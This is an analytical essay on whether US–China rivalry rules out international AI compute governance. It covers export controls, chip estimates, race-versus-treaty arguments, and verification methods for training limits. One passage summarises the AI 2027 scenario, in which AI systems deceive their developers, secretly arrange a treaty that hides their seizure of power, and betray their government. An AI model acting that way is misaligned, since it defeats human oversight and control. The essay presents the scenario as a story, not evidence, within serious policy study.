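# Does US–China AI rivalry make international compute governance impossible?

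## AI chips, export controls and what an agreement would limit

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and compute governance means setting or enforcing rules on AI by tracking, limiting or monitoring those chips. The United States has governed compute unilaterally since October 2022, when it began to restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Under an international agreement, states would also have to accept limits on their own chips and let rivals verify compliance. Such an agreement could achieve little without both the United States and China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, with China mobilising to close the gap.

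Some American strategists hold that the rivalry makes an agreement impossible, which can mean three different things. It can mean that the two governments would not want an agreement, because each expects to gain more from a lead than from mutual restraint. That thinking lay behind a 2024 proposal for a national American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. It can also mean that the governments could not verify an agreement, because either could train a forbidden model on hidden chips undetected. Or it can be a forecast that Washington and Beijing will not sign, regardless of their interests and of what engineers can build. Two governments may be able to verify a treaty that neither wants, or may both want one and still fail to conclude it, so each claim needs its own evidence.

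### Why chips, and how many

The usual case for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a chip in use by one party is unavailable to another, and its holder can shut others out. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power; 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before any cooling. Very few firms are able to make such chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. A state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data centre does not tell an inspector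 what its chips are computing.

An example shows the scale. Engineers measure a training run, the process that builds a model, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting line at 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimated size of the run that produced GPT-4. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, but the number remains a handy yardstick. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. Real training gets less than half of that: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its own training runs, gives 380 to 430 trillion useful operations per chip on up to 16,000 chips. Taking 4×10^14 as a round figure, the time for a run on N chips is

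time in seconds = 10^26 ÷ (N × 4×10^14)

The computation would take about 96 days with 30,000 chips and 7.9 years with 1,000. A government that hid 1,000 H100s from inspectors would therefore gain very little, at least by the standards of 2023. To get the result within about three months, it would have to hide an industrial site.

A fixed compute limit would become less effective as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years of progress at the slowest rate, 1,000 hidden chips could match the original run in about ten and a half months. After one year at the fastest rate, they could do it in seven weeks. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller clusters.

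How much this matters depends on what the agreement is for. Sastry and colleagues point out that existing capabilities get cheaper, but the newest ones have kept getting more expensive, so the leading models still come from a few very large sites. Two rivals who mainly fear each other's lead can therefore raise the compute limit as the frontier advances. But if they fear a particular capability that stays dangerous however cheap it becomes, a compute limit only delays access to it.

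Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is another gap. It takes far less hardware than training. Barnett gives 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model and a single cluster of only a few to run it. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing compute thresholds all attach duties only to training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so it also falls below any threshold set for large runs.

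Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes what a strict agreement would contain. States would ban training runs above a set size, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training cheaper. They would also accept international verification, in which each party checks that the others comply. Governments that wanted only to slow or steer development would need largely the same measures. Ordinary inference could continue as long as nobody had trained a catastrophically dangerous model. After that, inspectors would need to watch even small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult. Barnett therefore prefers to act early. The agreement would have to cover chips already sold as well as new ones, so it matters a good deal where chips go before it takes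 effect.

### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 controls covered both chips and chip-making equipment. The Biden administration widened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024, as ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* recounts. In its last days, in January 2025, the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

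Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, but the government restricted that too in 2025. The restriction cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed it. Later that year the administration eased the restrictions, and Phenomenal World (2025) reports that security experts and officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to the commerce secretary. In December 2025 the administration also dropped the presumption that it would refuse licences for the much stronger H200. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed H200 applications from China case by case, according to Tech Policy Press.

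The latest rule, by contrast, tightens controls. It took effect on 19 November 2026, around the time of that month's Trump–Xi summit, and deals mainly with remote access, because Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, calls it a rule on "super intelligence" technology. The White House has used that term for AI of every kind since September 2026, though elsewhere it means AI far better than the best human experts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is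 roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Four days later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, along with six other companies in South-East Asia. The H200 licences remain, so American policy at the end of 2026 is to sell China some good chips under licence while closing the routes by which it got unlicensed ones.

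### DeepSeek and the size of the gap

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems of the time, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. The V3 technical report lists 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At the rate used above, that is about 4×10^24 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the 10^26 threshold. A model that alarmed Washington would therefore have fallen far below the threshold in Washington's own reporting rule, which is a problem for any treaty designed around a fixed number.

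DeepSeek's result did not show that compute had stopped mattering. The 2.8 million hours exclude the experiments before the final run, and DeepSeek used American-designed chips. A laboratory with ten times the hardware can use the same efficient methods to train more capable models. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said that Chinese laboratories were short of compute because of export controls and limited capital, and that their best models trailed the American frontier by several months or more. Some of the apparent efficiency may also come from using American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's progress rests on capabilities extracted from them. The committee was making a case for tougher policy, so the word "much" should be treated with some caution, but developers everywhere do train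 models on the output of stronger ones, which takes far less compute than starting afresh.

The most concrete evidence of the present gap is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of one site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on the roofs, worked out how much computing power it could support, and matched the result to estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

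Seven per cent is small, but by the formula above, 81,000 H100-equivalents would still finish a 10^26 run in about 36 days, or rather longer given Huawei's less mature software. China is far behind in the race to build the largest models, but it can build models that a treaty might forbid.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese companies have more compute than these figures suggest, because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, counts chips from all these sources and puts the American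 compute advantage for 2027 at six- or sevenfold if Washington does not tighten its export controls.

Chinese chips are coming into real use. For inference, DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). For training, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, though they can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that they have begun to do so.

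### Leverage or containment

Defenders of the controls argue that they make an agreement more likely, because Washington can offer China chips that it needs and cannot make in sufficient numbers. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output, and that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's estimates fit this, since an H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 and three million of them would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. Rhodium Group describes another argument, from Anthropic and others, that the United States can risk slowing its own frontier development only if China slows down too. On this view, the controls make American restraint possible by holding China back.

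Export controls may also help with verification, because a licence leaves a record of who bought which chips and where they went. But smuggled chips leave no such record, and without the controls there would be no reason to smuggle them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute unless sellers have to identify their customers. The November 2026 rule should help with rented chips, but it does not help find chips already inside China.

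Critics argue that the controls pushed China to make its own chips. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips could in time produce a wholly separate supply chain and weaken anyone's ability to govern AI through compute. A later article in Tech Policy Press argues that this is now happening, with Huawei as the main beneficiary, because the controls convinced Chinese officials and firms that they had to become self-sufficient. It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused, because China had set itself targets for home-made chips in 2015, seven years before the controls, and would presumably have pursued them anyway, if more slowly.

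Rhodium Group's projections show how much the American advantage in 2030 depends on the growth of Chinese chip production. With strictly enforced export controls, the advantage is seventeenfold if Chinese production grows weakly and fivefold if it grows strongly. Under a more commercial policy, the figures are fivefold and threefold. If strict controls themselves pushed China from weak growth to strong, the United States would end up five times ahead, the same lead it would have under the commercial policy with weak Chinese growth, but without the revenue from chip sales. Rhodium Group does not claim that the controls have so large an effect, and nobody has measured it.

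A government that stops relying on American chip suppliers has shown that it distrusts them, but not that it would refuse inspection of its own chips. It may also have come to see any talk of limiting compute as an attempt to contain it, which would directly affect whether it wants an agreement, but its purchases of Huawei chips are not enough to show whether it has.

The shift does change who holds the records. The Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, contains processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms, so companies outside China know something about how many Huawei could have built. Its successor, the 950, depends much more on the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and CXMT. Production is still concentrated in a few large factories, and Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. But an inspector could count the factories' output only if Beijing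 allowed access.

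## Strategic arguments for racing and for agreeing

Whether a government wants an agreement depends on what it expects to get without one. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, helps to locate the disagreements. Suppose that two states have agreed to limit AI, and that one of them is thinking of cheating while its rival complies. T is the value of cheating unseen, R the value of mutual restraint, and P the value of an open race, which is what follows if inspectors catch the cheat and the deal collapses. If the chance of catching it is d, cheating is worth (1 − d)T + dP on average. The state keeps the deal if that is no more than R, which means

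d ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

Suppose a state's payoff is 10 if it cheats undetected (T), 6 if both sides hold back (R) and 2 if both race (P). Inspectors must then catch cheating at least half the time to deter it. If T rises to 20, they must catch it at least 78% of the time. If P is greater than R, the state would rather race than have both sides hold back. The required detection rate is then above 100%, so no inspection is enough.

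Nobody can measure these values, and the model leaves out a government's fear that its rival is already cheating. But better inspection changes only d, and the strategists below disagree mostly about T, R and P.

### The call for an American AGI project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, called for a race in November 2024. The top item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Racing makes sense if the United States expects to do better in a race than under mutual restraint (P is greater than R). The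 commission reasoned in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power.

The commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Its chapter describes the 2017 plan in which China's State Council aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, the "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy, large investments in chips, and military uses. It also cites Project 596, the crash programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. None of this shows that China has a current programme to build AGI, and the commission judged that the United States was ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total compute.

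In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported finding only a handful of references to AGI in the commission's 793-page annual report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Yet one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely said the commission had published no evidence for Helberg's claim, though he did not assert the opposite.

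Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, defended it differently to Axios (2025), saying that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This precautionary argument would hold whatever China was doing. The commission reasoned similarly about quantum computing in 2025, when it presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking machines and was probably hiding its best work. A defence planner may find such presumptions sensible, but a Chinese planner can make them too and cite a published American recommendation in support. When Axios raised the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one, a preference that does not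 address the possibility that neither government could control it.

The commission's own staff have since described a different Chinese strategy. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, distinguishes AGI from "general AI", a Chinese policy term for broadly capable systems that translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". According to Luong, China seeks leadership by using AI everywhere, especially in industry. Spending and training compute are consistent with this account. Four American companies put at least $350 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, while estimates for China run from under $40 billion to $98 billion. The largest Chinese training run that Luong lists, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4 used 33 times as much. But the figures might be similar if China badly wanted AGI and could not get the chips, and Luong leaves open whether China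 chose its strategy or had to adopt it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points to both causes. Chan was firmer, telling Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as the company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of going beyond it to superintelligence. Public evidence up to the spring of 2026 indicates that some Chinese firms were pursuing AGI with broad state support for AI, but it does not show a state project to build AGI first. A secret project is possible, but it would need many chips, which China was short of.

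The commission has not repeated its call in public. Its 2025 proposals on advanced chips, listed in the USCC's *Recommendations*, centre on export controls: tracking devices for the chips, and a rule that Chinese customers may rent the best ones through the cloud but not buy them. But one recommendation on advanced technology competition with China is classified, so outsiders cannot rule out that it concerns AGI. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), which summarises the 30 recommendations for 2026, mentions security reviews of Chinese open-weight models and new conditions on chip exports, but no AGI programme. The commission's leaders have changed since the 2024 report, but both new leaders had backed the AGI proposal. Randall Schriver, who defended the report alongside Kuiken, is now chair and Kuiken is vice chair, according to the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

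### Winning first, then dealing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AGI by about 2027. Companies could then run very many copies of it as AI researchers, which might compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so a lead of months could determine the outcome. Unlike Helberg's argument, Aschenbrenner's did not depend on China already racing. He expected Beijing to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood the stakes, building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from poorly secured American laboratories.

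Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" under those conditions. The arms control agreements of the late Cold War left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons. A side that secretly built more would still have faced devastating retaliation, so it had little to gain by cheating. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first state to build a few could dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner thought AI limits would resemble the second case, since a government that broke the agreement could pull decisively ahead before others responded. In the model, this means T is enormous. If T is 100, with R and P still at 6 and 2, inspectors must catch 96% of cheating.

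He did want a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington should then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, and China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. He argued that China would agree because it could no longer win, and that Washington would gain because a cornered China might otherwise attack.

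I would expect the difficulty to lie in the promise.

If the United States had superintelligence, it would no longer need China's consent to anything, so Beijing would have to trust a guarantee that it could not enforce. Chinese leaders who expect this have reason to steal, sabotage or fight before it happens. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, asked what the United States would do with a year's lead. Winning the race could prompt China and others to start racing in earnest, and if the United States could not use its lead to stop them, the lead would be worth much less than Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

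Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a related strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An "entente" of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, keep key hardware from its adversaries and gain military superiority through AI. It would then offer the benefits to a widening circle of countries in return for their support. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei put more weight on caution. He argued that withholding chips from autocracies could give democracies a few years' margin, some of which they could use to build AI more carefully. Restraint would then depend on the democracies' lead rather than on inspection, as it would under a treaty. The strategy works only if the leader is willing to give up part of its advantage.

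Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved between the two approaches. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most capable projects would probably need something like the IAEA, the agency that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. A year later, in a *Washington Post* article, Altman presented the choice as between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI and urged an American-led coalition to stay ahead. He now treated an IAEA for AI as only one of several possible models. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, he said again that the world may need such a body. The two ideas are compatible if the coalition leads and the agency comes later, but China would then be joining an institution that its rivals had designed.

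### Agreement between rivals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argued in *Reasoning through Arguments Against Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2024) that Washington and Beijing have a common interest even if they remain hostile in every other respect. He reasoned that if developers build systems more capable than people and cannot control them, everyone loses, whichever country built them.

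The effect on the model is large. If an open race could end in disaster for both sides, so that P is −10 instead of 2, then with T at 10 and R at 6, inspectors need to catch only 20% of cheating. A secret project could also go out of control, which lowers T, and if T falls below R, the state has no reason to cheat. Aschenbrenner also took the risk of losing control seriously. The two differ over whether a government that understood the danger would become more cautious or would decide that it had to reach superintelligence before a less careful rival did.

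Bengio named two conditions for a treaty, a common interest and a way to verify compliance, and admitted that verification is hard for AI because software is easy to change and hide. He proposed using hardware, with chips that could help enforce agreed rules. He also suggested learning from the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. He thought treaties might not work, but that governments should try because so much is at stake.

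This case depends on what leaders believe. A president who thinks engineers will keep AI under control has no reason to lower P, and will go on comparing the gains from victory with the gains from restraint. Bengio also worries that a government could use AI it does control to dominate others. That danger adds to the incentive to race, because it makes a successful cheat more powerful. An agreement would have to guard against both loss of control and domination, and evidence about loss of control would strengthen only half of the argument for it.

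If governments leave an agreement until superintelligence exists, they may no longer understand what they are signing. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, illustrates this risk. China steals a leading American model, which cuts the American lead to a few months. When researchers find signs that the newest American system is deceiving them, officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and the American and Chinese systems later arrange a treaty that hides their own seizure of power. In the other, the Americans slow down and rebuild their systems more safely. The AIs still negotiate a treaty, with new chips to enforce it, and the Chinese system secretly betrays its government. The scenario is a story, not evidence about what would happen.

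In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence without a formal agreement. They argued that a state that seeks AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it, first by espionage and cyberattack and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and used it to argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI, which they said would be conspicuous, alarming to China and easy to attack. In the model, sabotage penalises a state that is caught cheating and so lowers the value of cheating.

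The main objection to deterrence by sabotage is that governments may not see their rivals' AI projects clearly enough to know when to attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to happen before a project succeeds. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the proposal could encourage dangerous pre-emptive attacks. A government would have to judge when a rival's project had reached the threshold for sabotage, and whether an attack would stop it or merely start a war. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs good detection, as a treaty does, but it relies on spies because it has no inspectors, which a treaty could provide.

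### Whether there is one race to win

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to using China as a reason to leave AI unregulated. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that the United States could regulate AI without handing China the lead. Altman had recently warned the Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China catch up. Toner, Xiao and Ding found that Chinese language models lagged well behind and relied heavily on foreign research, and that American chip controls would make the gap harder to close. Beijing was also imposing demanding rules of its own, particularly on political content. Toner made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024.

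Some of that evidence is now out of date. DeepSeek and others have since come within months of the American frontier, which weakens any argument that relies on China being far behind. The evidence about the chip shortage is less dated, and the point about Chinese regulation never depended on the size of the gap. Toner's argument is about domestic rules, so it does not show that either country would accept foreign inspectors. But it does challenge the assumption that any restraint must make America lose its lead, and so implies a higher R in the model.

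Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also questions how much there is to win. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by inventing it first. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, helped by machine tools and mechanical engineers across many industries. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in the best model is worth little by itself and T is modest. Aschenbrenner would presumably reply that earlier technologies needed decades and millions of trained people to spread, while a superintelligence could do much of that work itself. We can't tell from history which of them is right, because no earlier technology could carry out its own research.

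Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, is more concerned with the effects of race rhetoric. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that it could bring about the race it described by making caution look like surrender. His *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state push for superintelligence, and that American advocates had nevertheless used the idea to resist regulation and cooperation. This bears on the fear that the model leaves out. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has little reason to comply, however good the inspectors are, and the USCC's recommendation gave Beijing grounds to suspect that the United States would cheat.

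If China does put adoption first, what a deal limits matters as much as whether China supports limits in principle. A cap on the largest training runs would hurt China relatively little, since it is already behind in those and can use slightly older models in its factories. It might still object to a cap that preserved the American lead. Limits on inference would be much harder for it to accept, because they would restrict the use of AI across the economy, which is where Chinese policymakers expect the gains to come from.

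## Engineering evidence on whether cheating could be detected

The IAEA is the usual model for inspecting AI. Governments declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check that the declared items are what the government says they are and that it has no others. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a design study led from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to chips. They note that the agency leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council, and that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

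Much of the comparison with nuclear inspection holds. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that come from a few factories. Inspectors can count them, watch them with sealed cameras and check building plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA already does at nuclear sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also adopts the IAEA's standard that equipment need not prevent tampering as long as tampering leaves traces.

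Misuse is harder to detect with chips than with fissile material. A stock of weapons-grade uranium is itself evidence of what its owner could be planning, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Chips also have far more legitimate uses. Inspecting them could expose some of their owners' most valuable secrets, above all the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. If a rival's inspectors copied a company's weights, the rival would have the model.

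In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, published an attack on the whole idea. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argued that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. One model can produce legal briefs, phishing emails and protein designs on the same day with "no inspectable change in inventory". They also expected China to cheat while American law held American companies to the treaty. (According to a closing note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section that contains the counting argument, which makes the argument no better or worse.)

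The objection is strong against a treaty that regulates what people do with finished models, but weaker against a limit on training, because inspectors would then be counting computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable, much the same properties that led Sastry and colleagues to favour governing AI through chips. When a data centre switches from inference to training, its chip inventory stays the same but its pattern of power use changes. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to deny China chips and chip-making tools, which assumes that someone can track them. Their evidence that the present controls leak is more troubling for a treaty, because its chip count could fail in the same places. But treaty inspectors would have access to Chinese sites, which American export officials mostly lack.

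### A treaty with a low limit

The most detailed treaty draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. As in the strict agreement that Barnett described, the coalition would track chips and monitor their use. Intelligence and police agencies would locate chips already sold.

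The upper limit is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the old American reporting rule. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4×10^24, would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and because algorithms keep improving. But a low limit is much harder to police. At the useful speed per chip assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden H100s would need years for a run of 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days for one of 10^24. A hundred could finish the smaller run in under ten months.

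The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. No measuring device can check compliance with this ban, because developing a new training method may take only a few people and a modest number of chips. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They believe the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

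### What inspectors would have to check

Baker and colleagues designed checks for a wider range of rules, but only for large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They divide the task into four parts. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that the operator did what it reported and that the reported work obeyed the rules. For undeclared work, they must confirm that known data centres are doing no unreported work and that no hidden data centres exist.

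A state that wants to cheat will do so wherever inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 98% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, the state will use a hidden site and face a 30% chance of being caught. In the previous section's incentive model, that chance would not deter a government that highly valued a secret lead.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four parts.

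| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they run | Partial versions exist, but capable attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Unproven; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
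| Analogue sensors | Outside meters record power use or heat, and inspectors re-run parts of the declared work | Small experiments only; the re-runs need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start now |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Already in use |

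Combining layers makes detection more likely. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site would together have a 66% chance. But the three layers that are ready all depend on people, so a state would weaken all three at once if it entrusted its project to a small, closely watched group. That would be difficult today, since Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They warn that automation could shrink such teams.

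Physical inspection could also begin at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They found that most other methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for technology. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links and an external link fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

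Security features built into the chips will take the longest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Checking work without seeing it

Inspectors could check that an operator did the work it declared by re-running random pieces of it and comparing the results. They would need the operator's model and data, which the operator may want to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the checks in a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and secure the computers, and the operator would control what information left the building, perhaps only a pass or a fail.

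Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the step before that. It would sit on the cables into and out of a data centre and compute a hash of everything that passed, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors could pick records at random and have the operator send the originals to a secure facility, where a false record would not match its hash or could not be reproduced. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

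1 − (1 − p)^k

Making 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand, however much data the site handled. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, but they have published only a design. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it would not stop the work itself. Their proposal does not cover hidden sites.

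### Experiments on one to eight chips

In 2026, several groups tested whether inspectors could recognise training from external signs. A physical reason to expect they could is that a chip training a model must work out how to adjust the weights as well as run the model, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it once.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, covering training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific simulation. They then fitted a program to tell training from everything else, and it was right 98.2% of the time. Accuracy was above 99% when they tested the program on a chip model left out of the fitting.

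The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, it would flag about 3,000 chips at any moment at a compliant site with 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to look for many chips flagged together rather than investigate each flag. A bigger problem is that the readings came from the chips themselves, through software that the operator controls. The result holds only if nobody can falsify the readings, and preventing that would require protective hardware that does not exist yet.

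An outside probe avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to their program. The method needs physical access to the chips and probably constant on-site monitoring, so a government would have to accept foreign equipment inside its data centres. In both experiments, detection fell when the operator disguised the training, in the worst cases to below half, although the disguise generally slowed the training.

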